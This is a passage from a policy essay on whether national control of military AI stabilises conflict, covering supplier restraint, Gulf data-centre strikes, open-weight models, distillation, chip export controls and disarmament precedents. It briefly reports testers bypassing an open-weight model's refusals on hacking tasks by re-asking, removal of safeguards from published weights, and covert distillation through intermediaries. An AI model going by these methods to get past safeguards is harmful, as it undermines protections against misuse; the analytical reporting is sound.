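| 8 states, 10 hostile pairs | 10 | 10% |
| The same, but a supplier halves the risk in 4 of the pairs | 10 | 8% |

The third row could describe an alliance of five states facing an alliance of two, with one neutral state. The other 18 pairs hardly matter, because governments that trust each other forgive accidents. In February 2009 a British and a French submarine, each built to carry nuclear missiles, collided in the Atlantic. The two navies had kept their patrol routes secret even from each other. They repaired the submarines and no crisis followed. That outcome would have been much less certain if one of the submarines had been Russian. Sovereignty therefore adds less risk among allies than among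 rivals.

But most of the increase in the table comes from the spread of the weapons. If all eight states bought their AI from a single exporter, there would still be eight armies and 28 pairs. Buying lowers the risk only if the exporter restrains its customers. In the last row, where it does, states that switched to building at home would add about two percentage points to the risk. If the exporter could stop the alliance of five from acting without permission, the five would count as one decision-maker with two hostile pairs, and the risk would fall to 2 per cent. Even that overstates the exporter's effect, because a veto over decisions doesn't prevent malfunctions.

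### Suppliers as a brake

A state that builds its own weapons avoids the restraints that a supplier can impose on a buyer. A supplier can refuse to sell a weapon, limit its use, or withhold the updates and data it needs. Supplier governments have a reason to do this, because they may have to rescue a customer that starts a war it can't win.

Ukraine allows a rough comparison between weapons under foreign and national control. Until November 2024 the United States barred it from firing American long-range missiles into Russia, for fear of escalation. Ukraine's own long-range drones were not subject to that rule, and in 2024 they repeatedly hit Russian oil refineries. On 1 June 2025 Ukrainian agents launched home-made drones from lorries deep inside Russia and damaged or destroyed bombers of types that can carry nuclear weapons. The White House said that Trump had not known about the attack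 in advance. Ukraine's security service said that AI took over guidance when a drone lost its signal.

An American veto might well have stopped that attack. Russia responded with large missile and drone strikes on Ukrainian cities, which it had already been launching, and did not use nuclear weapons. So national control allowed Ukraine to take a bigger risk, but the escalation Washington feared didn't follow.

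A supplier may also restrain the defender instead of the attacker. When Washington paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine in March 2025, it held back Ukraine but left Russia free to continue, which makes attacking more attractive. In other wars, suppliers hardly try to restrain either side. Pakistan gets most of its imported weapons from China, but no public account of its fighting with India in May 2025 describes China or any of India's suppliers threatening to cut off either country. The outside pressure for a ceasefire came through diplomacy.

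Companies are a weaker restraint on military use of AI than governments, and some don't want to be a restraint at all. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said in AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026) that "choices about deployment and usage are not our business". He thought a defence ministry had far more legitimacy to make them, and asked what right a company had to tell soldiers what they may do. Defence brought in 10 to 15 per cent of Mistral's revenue at the time, and its military customers were France, Singapore and Luxembourg. If Mensch meant what he said, Singapore would be no less restrained if it replaced Mistral's model with its own.

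Mensch did accept one responsibility, choosing whom the company works with. That can keep a model away from a reckless government, but it does nothing about a respectable customer that becomes reckless after the sale. Asked about AI escaping human control, he also told AFP that Mistral always puts its systems in places "where we can unplug them". In the same interview, he guaranteed customers "total sovereignty over weapons operation". The two promises are compatible only if the customer controls the shutdown.

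Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business after trying to keep two limits on its product, so other companies have a commercial reason to agree with Mensch. The claim that sovereignty removes a restraint is therefore strongest for weapons that come with another government's conditions, and weak for a model from a company that sets no conditions.

### Immature and incompatible systems

Governments that want independence often accept a worse product to get it. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, published by the London institute Chatham House, calls the extra cost a "sovereignty premium". Her example is OneWeb, a European satellite internet service. Its orders grew in 2025 because governments feared that an American supplier would cut them off, although Starlink remained far more mature.

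An immature military system could raise more false alarms. Suppose an air-defence program near a tense border checks 500 aircraft a day and mistakes a harmless one for an attacker once in 100,000 checks. Its crew would face a false alarm every 200 days on average, or every 40 days if a newer program made the mistake once in 20,000 checks. Any of these alarms could lead an officer to fire. Bego expects the risks of switching to less tested products to shrink as those products gain users, so the danger is greatest in the first years.

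A foreign system may also be proven only in conditions unlike the buyer's. Bego cites reports that Ukrainian AI and drones routinely outperform Western ones because Ukraine can test them in battle and change them quickly. The United States, which has the most mature systems, is also in a hurry, as Hegseth's orders to remove testing requirements show. The immaturity of national systems is an argument against rushing them rather than against national control itself. A programme with ten years to replace a reliable import can wait until the new system works, whereas a government that has just lost its supplier can't. But Bego also warns that governments and national AI companies can become so dependent on each other that both feel pressure to drop safeguards and field products early.

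Separate national AI stacks could also become incompatible, Bego thinks, if countries' technical standards diverge too far. Two allied armies might then classify the same drone differently, and one might shoot while the other holds fire. Shared data formats of the kind Wei and Shu propose would prevent much of this, and allies have managed similar differences between their tanks and radios for decades. Incompatibility is more likely to make it harder for allies to operate together than to start a war.

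Bego's argument about cyberattacks is less obvious and more worrying. States that share software and networks have a reason to hold back, because an attack on a rival may also hurt the attacker. If each country ran its own software and networks, an attacker would have less to fear. But that fear didn't prevent the 2017 attack with the NotPetya malware, which Britain and other governments attributed to Russia. NotPetya spread from Ukraine around the world and did an estimated $10 billion of damage, some of it to Russian companies. The damage travelled so far because so many organisations used the same systems. Separation would probably make cyberattacks more tempting but limit the damage from each one, and nobody has good evidence about which effect is larger.

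### When civilian AI looks like a weapon

A government that wants its own military AI usually has to get it from its own technology companies. Bego argues that these close ties make other countries suspicious of everything the companies sell. China, for example, expects private companies to help modernise its armed forces under its policy of "civil–military fusion". Officials in Washington therefore regard virtually all Chinese technology as potentially military, and they cite the policy to justify restricting chip sales to China. If dozens of governments adopt national champions, the same suspicion could extend to all of them.

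That would make the security dilemma worse, since even a commercial data centre could look like rearmament. But buying abroad only moves the ties between companies and armies to the exporting country. American AI companies, for example, already work closely with the Pentagon. Building at home adds to the suspicion mainly where a country's companies would otherwise have stayed out of military work. Bego's paper is also advice to businesses about future markets, and she calls its projections "inevitably speculative".

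Frazier goes further and warns that pursuing sovereignty for defence could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Once governments treat AI as a matter of national security, they have a reason to steer its development through approved institutions. The cost of chips and data centres also favours large groups with state backing and links to the defence ministry. Military uses then get most of the money and attention, countries stop sharing research, and each government faces the hostile competition it had been preparing for.

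Relations between the United States and China fit this pattern fairly well. American limits on chip sales pushed China to make more of its own. China's apparent success alarmed Washington, which tightened the limits again in 2025, as Bego recounts. However, this cycle escalated in large part because a supplier used its customer's dependence against it. A country that could count on its supplier would have less reason to seek independence, so coercion is at least partly to blame. A milder version is happening in Europe. In 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that Washington would object to European arms tenders that excluded American companies, and the Trump administration has since threatened tariffs. If such quarrels made Moscow doubt that the United States would defend Europe, they would weaken deterrence even if every European system worked perfectly.

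Frazier proposes two remedies. Governments could put a fixed share of their military AI budgets, perhaps 5 per cent, into independent institutions that develop AI for health, climate or education. This is easy to adopt because no state gives up any control, but for the same reason it would barely reassure a rival, which would still face the other 95 per cent. More ambitiously, countries could agree to share AI technology by default and to justify any decision to withhold it. Inspectors would check compliance, and countries that kept the rules would get better access to scarce goods such as advanced chips. This directly addresses the fear of being cut off, but it depends on states trusting suppliers' promises, which they no longer do.

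### Data centres as targets

Before dawn on 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Amazon said the drones "directly struck" both, and that another landed near a third centre in Bahrain and damaged it (Fortune, 2026). The attack took two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirati network offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, and banking, payment and delivery services failed across the region.

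On 21 July Iran struck Amazon in Bahrain again and claimed to have destroyed the company's main site there with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Amazon declined to comment, but satellite images showed extensive damage, according to CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026). By early August Iran and the United States had attacked at least five data centres between them, including one of Iran's own. The strikes also permanently destroyed some customers' data, according to Tangermann's *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (2026).

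Clancy and Naugle expect more of this as AI becomes an instrument of national power. During the Cold War, military planners kept lists of enemy airfields and missile silos, and they think the data centres that train and run military AI could now be added to such lists. Iran also threatened Stargate UAE, a $30 billion AI data centre in Abu Dhabi, but had not carried out the threat when Clancy and Naugle wrote.

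The data centres damaged in the Gulf attacks belonged to an American company, Amazon, so the attacks should not be counted as a harm caused by sovereignty. Iran said it struck Amazon because the company serves American military intelligence. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) attributes the attacks to the choice of supplier. To get American chips, the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain had to phase out equipment from China's Huawei, and G42 later became one of only two non-American companies on an Iranian target list.

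Responsible Statecraft is less careful when it writes that the cloud serving Gulf banks was also processing targeting data for the war. American forces ran Claude on Amazon's cloud, but Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, notes that it isn't known whether the strikes affected any American military work. Iran's stated motive is clear either way. A centre that served only Emirati forces would have given Iran less reason to attack, unless the Emirates had joined the war.

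Ukraine provides better evidence that keeping computing inside a country can be a weakness. Microsoft reported in 2022 that an early Russian cruise missile attack had targeted a Ukrainian government data centre. Ukraine kept its government working by moving its data to commercial clouds elsewhere in Europe, which Russia could not bomb without attacking NATO members. Microsoft sells cloud services and had a strong commercial interest in giving this account, but the location of the data centres supports it.

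A state that brings all its military computing home gives up this protection. If it relies on two or three buildings, an enemy gains by striking first, because hitting them in the first hour could leave the state's forces without their targeting and planning software. The buildings are also hard to protect. Kahn quotes Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, who points out that an attacker can take a centre offline by knocking out some of its chillers. More sites or copies abroad would help. Estonia keeps backups of important government data in Luxembourg on servers it controls, so a state can control its computing without keeping all of it within range of its enemy.

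### How national control could steady a conflict

The best argument that sovereignty makes conflict more stable is that a rival can't hope for a foreign supplier to cut off a country's technology if the country controls it. In a March 2026 poll cited by Bego, 86 per cent of Europeans thought it plausible that the US government might suddenly restrict Europe's access to important technology. If Moscow shares that opinion, it may expect European forces that depend on American software to lose access to it when they need it most.

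Building software at home improves deterrence only when the rival has more doubts about the foreign supplier than about the home-built product. Suppose an attacker would gain 60 if the defender's software stopped working and lose 40 if it kept working. The attacker then gains on average only if the chance of a failure is above 40 per cent. An imported system with a 45 per cent chance of a cut-off would invite an attack, and a home-built one with a 20 per cent chance of breaking down would deter it. But an import from a supplier with only a 5 per cent chance of backing out would deter better than either.

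A foreign supplier may also add to deterrence by having its staff on site. A Russian attack on a Polish headquarters where American engineers work could kill Americans, and Russia has to consider how the United States would respond. A Polish system would have that protection only if American soldiers were nearby for other reasons, as they are in Poland.

On the other hand, relying on a supplier abroad can spread a war. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at King's College London quoted by Kahn, says local wars could become regional or even global as enemies attack the distant command and data centres that control drones. If a country at war ran its drones from servers in a neutral state, its enemy would have a reason to bomb that state. Domestic servers would keep the damage inside the countries already fighting.

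Separate systems also avoid a single point of failure. In July 2024, one faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Suppose the eight states in the accident example all used one exporter's model, and that a single flaw in it, with a 1 per cent chance of appearing each year, caused accidents in all 28 pairs at once. The average would still be 0.28 accidents a year, the same as with eight independent systems, but the accidents would happen together. Other governments can mediate after a single accident, but not when they are all dealing with accidents of their own. Bego similarly argues that a wider range of developers in a market reduces the risk that everyone builds the same thing. The advantage disappears if the eight supposedly national systems all start from the same downloaded model.

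A government that built a system should also understand it better than one that bought it. If one of its drones hits a third country's convoy, officials may have only hours to explain what went wrong. Engineers who have the code, training data and logs can start investigating immediately, while a buyer may have to wait for the vendor. This advantage is smaller for large neural networks than for ordinary software, because even a large model's developers often can't say why it produced a particular answer. In either case, the explanation helps only if the rival believes it.

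Torsten Reil, co-founder of Helsing, adds an ethical reason. In remarks quoted by Bego, he said that Europe should control "the ethics side" of its systems, including how much autonomy it is prepared to accept. A German government that wanted a person to approve every strike could have its engineers build that rule into the software, without depending on an exporter that prefers speed. But the same control would let a government remove limits that a foreign supplier would have kept. Bego expects that some countries may even advertise the lack of safeguards when they sell AI abroad.

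### The British and French nuclear forces

Supporters of national control also argue that having several governments decide separately whether to respond complicates an attacker's plans. NATO had some experience of this during the Cold War. A Soviet planner might have guessed that an American president would not risk New York to save Hamburg, but Britain and France also had nuclear weapons and were much closer to the fighting. If the planner put the chance of a nuclear response at 50 per cent for the United States and 30 per cent each for Britain and France, and treated the decisions as independent, the chance of at least one responding would be 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 76 per cent.

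In 1962 US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara described small independent nuclear forces as "dangerous, expensive, prone to obsolescence, and lacking in credibility as a deterrent". By 1974 the American government had changed its position, at least officially. In the Ottawa declaration that June, it and the other NATO members stated that the British and French forces could play "a deterrent role of their own" and that these forces strengthened deterrence for the whole alliance.

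Comparing Britain and France also comes close to comparing buying with building. France makes its own missiles. Britain bought Polaris missiles from the United States in the 1960s and now draws its Trident missiles from a stock it shares with the US Navy, though it builds its own submarines and warheads. A British prime minister can order a launch without American permission. The declaration made no distinction between the two forces, which suggests that the power to fire mattered and the source of the missiles did not. If the Americans stopped servicing the missiles, Britain would lose its force over some years, but not during a crisis.

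This precedent supports decision sovereignty more than building at home, and it has limits. Nobody can show that the extra centres of decision prevented a war, because American nuclear weapons protected Western Europe throughout. The extra centres that raise the chance of a deliberate response from 50 to 76 per cent also raise the chance of an accidental one. Britain and France kept that chance low by having small forces, hiding most of their weapons in submarines that had no need to fire quickly, and leaving the single decision to launch to a president or prime minister. Targeting software and drones, by contrast, are involved in hundreds of decisions a day, often close to the enemy, and junior officers make many of them.

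A war can also be harder to end when several governments make their own decisions. An attacker that wants to stop has to satisfy each government that can keep fighting alone, and any one of them can spoil a ceasefire.

### When each case holds

Building military AI at home is most likely to make conflict less stable when it frees a government from a foreign supplier that was willing and able to hold it back from attacking. The danger is greater if the country has a hostile neighbour, hurriedly replaces a reliable import and keeps its computing in a few buildings that the neighbour can reach. India and Pakistan are hostile and close together, so an immature system in either army would be a serious risk. Losing foreign restraint would matter less for them, since their suppliers don't seem to have restrained them in 2025.

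National control is more likely to be stabilizing when a rival expects the foreign supplier to back out and believes that the domestic system works. The European members of NATO come closest to meeting these conditions, because they pose almost no threat to one another and their hostile relationships are with Russia. If Moscow expects the United States to fight beside Poland, for example, Maven is a better deterrent than an untried Polish copy. If Moscow expects the Americans to switch Maven off, the Polish system is better, provided it isn't so new that Moscow expects it to fail as well.

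A state can also get much of the stabilizing effect without building its own system. If Poland ran its own copy of Maven and could change the software's limits, its position would resemble Britain's with Trident. The United States would keep some influence through updates and satellite data, which it might use to restrain a reckless Polish government or to pressure a prudent one.

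## Whether the spread of military AI can be reversed

If Poland held its own copy of Maven, the United States could not switch it off or take it back. People who argue that every state must keep up with its rivals often generalise from cases like this. They claim that military AI has spread so widely that nobody can reverse its spread, so holding back achieves nothing.

The argument groups together knowledge of how to build AI, trained models, components such as chips and drone parts, and military units' ability to use all of these in a war. The spread of some of these is much easier to reverse than the spread of others.

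| What spreads | Can states slow it? | Can they stop it? | Can they undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Yes, through secrecy | Not for long | No, though practical skills fade |
| Trained models | Yes, if developers keep them private | Only before publication | Not after publication |
| Chips and drone parts | Yes for advanced chips, barely for drone parts | Only partly, even for the best chips | Over years, as they wear out |
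| Working capability | Yes | Yes, each in its own forces | Yes, and states have done it with other weapons |

### Knowledge

*Attention Is All You Need*, a paper by researchers at Google, made the basic design behind today's language models public in 2017, and no government can take that knowledge back from the world's engineers.

Secrecy can delay a rival's next step, but it can also alert the rival that there is something to hide. In 1940 physicists in the United States stopped publishing their work on nuclear fission. Two years later the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the leading researchers no longer appeared in the journals, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. AI companies now keep their best methods private too, but rivals can see what is possible by using their products, as DeepSeek did with OpenAI's o1.

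### Why nobody can recall a published model

A trained model is a file of numbers, called parameters or weights. A trillion parameters at one byte each make a one-terabyte file, which fits on a portable drive. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the files of their leading models private. Most customers send questions and get answers, so the company can watch for misuse, ban a user or withdraw the model.

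A company that publishes a model's weights gives up all of this. Anyone can copy the file, train the safeguards out of it and run it on a private machine. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute calls the result a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" when the model has dangerous abilities. DeepSeek V4-Pro's safeguards were weak to begin with. When the model refused some of the institute's hacking tasks, testers got around the refusals by asking again a few times.

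An open-weight model doesn't improve unless someone retrains it, so its military value depends partly on how far it trails the best private models. Raschka (2026) made the latest measurement of this gap in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index built to compare models over time. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the best model overall, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and by this method it grows by one day each day until someone publishes a better open-weight model.

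Other measurements give longer delays. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports some of them in *Open-weight models*, a collection of its studies. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports the longest, an eight-month delay measured by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre.

| Who measured | What | Open-weight model | Delay |
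|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall ability | Average of the best since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | Overall ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |

It is unclear whether the gap is narrowing. AISI put the gap in hacking at 6 to 10 months in 2025 and has since reported a smaller one, while Epoch AI's estimate of the overall gap rose slightly, from 3 months to 4. Raschka also points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so the gap to the best existing model is probably longer.

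A delay of a few months hardly matters to a staff officer who wants reports summarised, but in cyber operations it gives defenders a short time to find and fix weaknesses with the better model before attackers have a similar one. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, could study fixes to the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users, and turn them into working attacks for about $1,000 each. No government can now take that ability away from the people who downloaded the model, although Firefox's developers can make it less useful by getting fixes to users faster.

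Running a large model takes expensive hardware, which keeps some users from running one for a while. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the leading models from a year or less earlier.

### Copying a model through its answers

Keeping a model's weights private doesn't fully protect it, because a rival can use the model's answers to train its own. In distillation, developers send a large number of questions to a strong model, the teacher, and train a weaker one, the student, to give similar answers. If the teacher writes out its reasoning, the student can learn the steps as well as the result.

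Distillation is cheap, though not as cheap as some accounts suggest. In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026), a computer scientist compares the $600 cost of a 2023 Stanford experiment with the $82,000 cost of training Meta's Llama model. But the Stanford team started with a Llama model that Meta had already trained, and taught it with answers from an OpenAI model. The $600 covered only this additional training, not the cost of training the original Llama model.

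In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the companies had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies bought access through middlemen known as "transfer stations", which hid where the requests came from, and spread the traffic over many accounts. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, and say DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data it took.

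The advisory describes the copying methods in detail but is much weaker on their effect, with no estimate of how good the Chinese models would have been without the copying. Some of its dates are also inconsistent. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025, eight months after R1 came out. The models it lists for Moonshot include GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released for free.

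Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the Americans in July. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, and the three agencies agree that it is a legitimate technique. They object to how the companies got access, which broke the American firms' terms of use.

The two sides also disagree about how much distillation explains the narrowing gap. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Elbaum calls it "a major driver". The case of Kimi K3 suggests that the people familiar with the developers may be closer to the truth. The agencies say Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. By Raschka's dates, Fable 5 came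 out in early June 2026, and AISI reported that Moonshot had announced it would release K3's weights at the end of July. If so, the copied data can have shaped only the last weeks of training. Those weeks matter a good deal for coding and reasoning, but Moonshot must already have had a strong model by then.

The agencies advise American companies to detect suspected distillers and subtly alter the answers they receive, which may provide a better test. If this works and Chinese models then fall well behind, Washington was right that distillation had kept them close. Even then, the Chinese companies would keep what their models have already learned.

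### DeepSeek in the Chinese armed forces

DeepSeek publishes its weights, so Chinese arms companies can build on its models without asking permission. In February 2025 the state-owned company Norinco unveiled the P60, a military vehicle that runs on DeepSeek and can carry out support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour, according to TechCentral's *How Beijing’s army of robot dogs and AI drones could redefine warfare* (2025). In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, counted dozens of Chinese military procurement documents in six months of 2025 for tools based on DeepSeek's models.

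*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, from CSET, another Washington research group, found requests for models from Alibaba and iFlytek as well. It adds that Chinese companies trained many of these models, including DeepSeek's, on American-designed chips.

The documents are good evidence that the Chinese military wants these models and can get them, but they don't show how well its soldiers use them. A procurement notice is only a request, and a vehicle at a launch event may be a long way from a working unit. Reuters reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records but, as the Taipei Times (2025) noted, could not verify all the tenders that Jamestown had seen. The defence ministry, DeepSeek and Norinco did not answer Reuters' questions.

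### Chips and drone parts

Advanced chips are the easiest part of military AI to control, because so few companies can make them. The United States began banning exports of its best AI chips to China in 2022. Chinese companies then rented the same chips in data centres abroad, which the ban did not prevent.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close that route. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Moonshot responded within days of the announcement by dropping a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot would expect the time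 between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access entirely.

Raschka's method gives a rough estimate of the rule's effect. Suppose each Moonshot model is two months behind the leaders when it is published. If Moonshot publishes every six months, the gap grows to eight months before the next release and averages five. If it publishes once a year, the gap grows to fourteen months and averages eight. The rule would therefore add about three months to the average delay, if no other company published anything better in the meantime. It could add more if each new model also came out further behind.

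Some banned chips still reach China despite export controls. Bloomberg obtained documents that show Moonshot renting 32 servers with Nvidia's banned B300 chips inside China, though Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). At the usual eight chips per server, that would be 256 chips, an eighth of the number DeepSeek said it used to train V3. The black-market price of a B300 rack has risen to $2.8 million (Downing, 2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*). The high price means that the controls are limiting supply, even though some chips are getting through.

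Controls on chips do little at first about the ones a country already has. But unlike downloaded models, those chips wear out over the years.

Drone parts are much harder to restrict. The motors, batteries and cameras in a small attack drone are similar to those in toys, electric bicycles and phones, and China makes most of them for both sides in Ukraine. The AI on board needs only a small chip. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that finds its own targets with a small Nvidia computer of a kind sold for robots. Sanctions had not kept the computer out of Russia.

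### Why some armies can use what others only buy

An army that has AI models and drones may still be unable to fight with them. Elbaum calls access to the best models a necessary condition for an advantage in war, but concedes that the advantage also depends on testing the models and fitting them into the forces.

Michael Horowitz argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the spread of a military innovation depends on its cost and on how much an army has to change to use it. Cost depends on the unit price and on whether civilian industry already makes the technology. Armies find change easier if they fund experiments, define their main task broadly, and have not built up habits and interest groups over decades.

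Aircraft carriers require a lot of money and organisational change, and a century after the first ones, only a few navies operate large carriers well. Suicide bombing costs almost nothing, but Horowitz found that older militant groups such as the IRA mostly did not adopt it, while newer ones did. On this theory, a cheap weapon that requires big organisational changes should favour young, flexible organisations over rich, established ones.

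Small drones in Ukraine fit this description. A basic attack drone costs about $500, so a million cost less than a twentieth as much as America's newest aircraft carrier. Ukraine had far less money than Russia but adapted faster. Volunteers and small companies built drones for particular brigades, and in 2024 the government made uncrewed systems a separate branch of the armed forces. It also began giving units points for confirmed hits, and units could spend those points on more drones.

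The operators' skill makes a large difference to what the drones achieve. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a London defence institute, estimated in early 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the operators' skill and the part of the front. Armies that can easily afford drones but lack that experience have done badly. In a 2025 exercise in Estonia, a team of about ten Ukrainians playing the enemy against NATO troops "destroyed" 17 armoured vehicles in half a day, the *Wall Street Journal* reported.

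Horowitz's theory fits Russia less well. Russia's army is old, centralised and slow to admit mistakes, so it should have adapted badly, and at first it did. But by 2024 it was using drones guided through long fibre-optic cables, which jamming can't affect, on a larger scale than Ukraine, and that August it set up a centre called Rubicon, whose crews hunt Ukrainian drone operators. Heavy losses can evidently force an army to change when peacetime reforms would not. The theory therefore predicts how fast capability spreads in peacetime better than it predicts which armies will never get it.

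Bego divides the AI race into contests to develop the best models, to spread AI through an economy and to find uses for it, and thinks smaller countries have a better chance in the last two. Their scarce resource is an army that can learn, which they can't buy from a supplier. Drone crews and programmers in Ukraine have to keep changing their software and radio frequencies because the other side keeps adapting, so an army that stopped practising would soon lose much of its skill, even if it kept all its equipment.

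### Can a weapon be uninvented?

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, argued in 1995 that even the practical skill needed to build nuclear weapons is easily lost. They interviewed weapons designers and concluded that building a bomb takes judgement that people learn from one another at work and can't fully write down. If every country stopped designing bombs and the last designers died without training successors, the weapons would be partly uninvented. Someone could build them again, but it would be more like inventing them than following a recipe.

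One of their examples is the Soviet bomb, which took four years even though Soviet scientists had a detailed description of the American design from the spy Klaus Fuchs. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since they also had to find uranium and build reactors. A later American case supports the argument better. In the 2000s the United States needed more of a secret warhead material, code-named Fogbank, but no longer knew how to make it. Engineers rebuilt the process from the records, but it failed. They eventually discovered that the original process had depended on an impurity in one ingredient. Nobody had noticed the impurity at the time, and modern purification removed it.

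In the 1960s, the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists to design a nuclear bomb from public information alone. They produced a credible design in about three years. Design knowledge may therefore be fairly easy to recover, although building a bomb is harder.

The argument applies poorly to trained models. A copy of a model's weights is a working product, not a blueprint for one, and it already contains much of the judgement of the people who trained it. It will run as well in twenty years as it does today on a suitable computer. A warhead needs people to maintain it, partly because half of the tritium in a modern one decays in about twelve years.

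The comparison with nuclear weapons fits the people who build and use AI models better than it fits the models themselves. Training a new leading model still takes teams who know which of many small choices matter, and an army that uses a model for targeting needs officers who have learned when to distrust it. If those teams broke up, their skills would fade as the bomb designers' did, but more slowly and less completely, because civilian companies would keep training models and running drones for their own reasons. Nuclear weapons design had no large civilian industry to preserve its skills.

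### Weapons that states gave up

States have repeatedly stopped fielding weapons that they knew how to make. South Africa built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them all at the beginning of the 1990s, and let international inspectors check. It kept the highly enriched uranium and many of the people who had worked on the bombs. The government gave up the bombs mainly because its reasons for having them had gone: Cuban troops were leaving Angola, and the Cold War and apartheid were ending.

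Chemical weapons also show, on a far larger scale, that governments can destroy weapons but not the knowledge of how to make them. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its stockpile, completing the destruction of the more than 72,000 tonnes that governments had declared under the 1993 ban, but the chemistry is still in textbooks. A Japanese cult made sarin and killed 13 people with it on the Tokyo underground in 1995, and Syria's government used it on a suburb of Damascus in 2013. The ban did not prevent every use, but most armies no longer plan to fight with gas.

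The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme, which Russia admitted only in 1992. The ban had no inspectors, and laboratories are easy to disguise. Software is even easier to disguise, so any agreement on military AI would be hard to verify.

In 1995, states banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. No army had come to depend on them yet, though China had already offered one for sale. Armies went on using lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, so the ban removed one use of a technology that kept spreading. The laser ban is therefore a closer parallel than a nuclear weapons ban for a rule against one use of AI, such as firing without human approval.

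These examples make restraint look easier than it is, because in most of them the weapon was of doubtful use or its owner no longer needed it. Britain proposed abolishing submarines at the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, but France refused, and navies have kept them because they work. Target-finding software and cheap drones look closer in military usefulness to submarines than to blinding lasers.

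Like military AI, landmines are useful, but most states gave them up. Members of the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines destroyed more than 50 million of them, and Finland finished destroying its stock of about a million in 2015. Then Russia, which had never joined the treaty, invaded Ukraine and laid mines on a vast scale. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice that they would leave the treaty. All five had left by February 2026, while about 160 countries remained.

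The knowledge of how to make mines was as available in 2015 as in 2025. Finland changed its mind about whether it needed them, and it had to find new ones because it had destroyed the old. A similar reversal could happen much faster with military AI. An army could remove its drones' ability to fire without an operator in one software update and restore it in the next, as long as it kept the drones and the crews who know how to use them.

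## Whether a state must keep up with its rivals

People who argue that a state must keep up with its rivals in military AI expect most acts of restraint to be reversed, as Finland's landmine ban was. Their best-known spokesman is Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, which makes Maven.

### The argument and its premises

In the *New York Times* essay *Our Oppenheimer Moment*, Karp (2023) compares today's AI to the atomic bomb and rejects calls to halt its development. Adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates", he writes, and hesitation over military AI "will be punished". He borrows Thomas Schelling's idea that the power to hurt is bargaining power, so a state without the best tools of force will negotiate badly. But he also calls for barriers that would stop AI programs from connecting themselves to power grids, defence networks and air traffic control.

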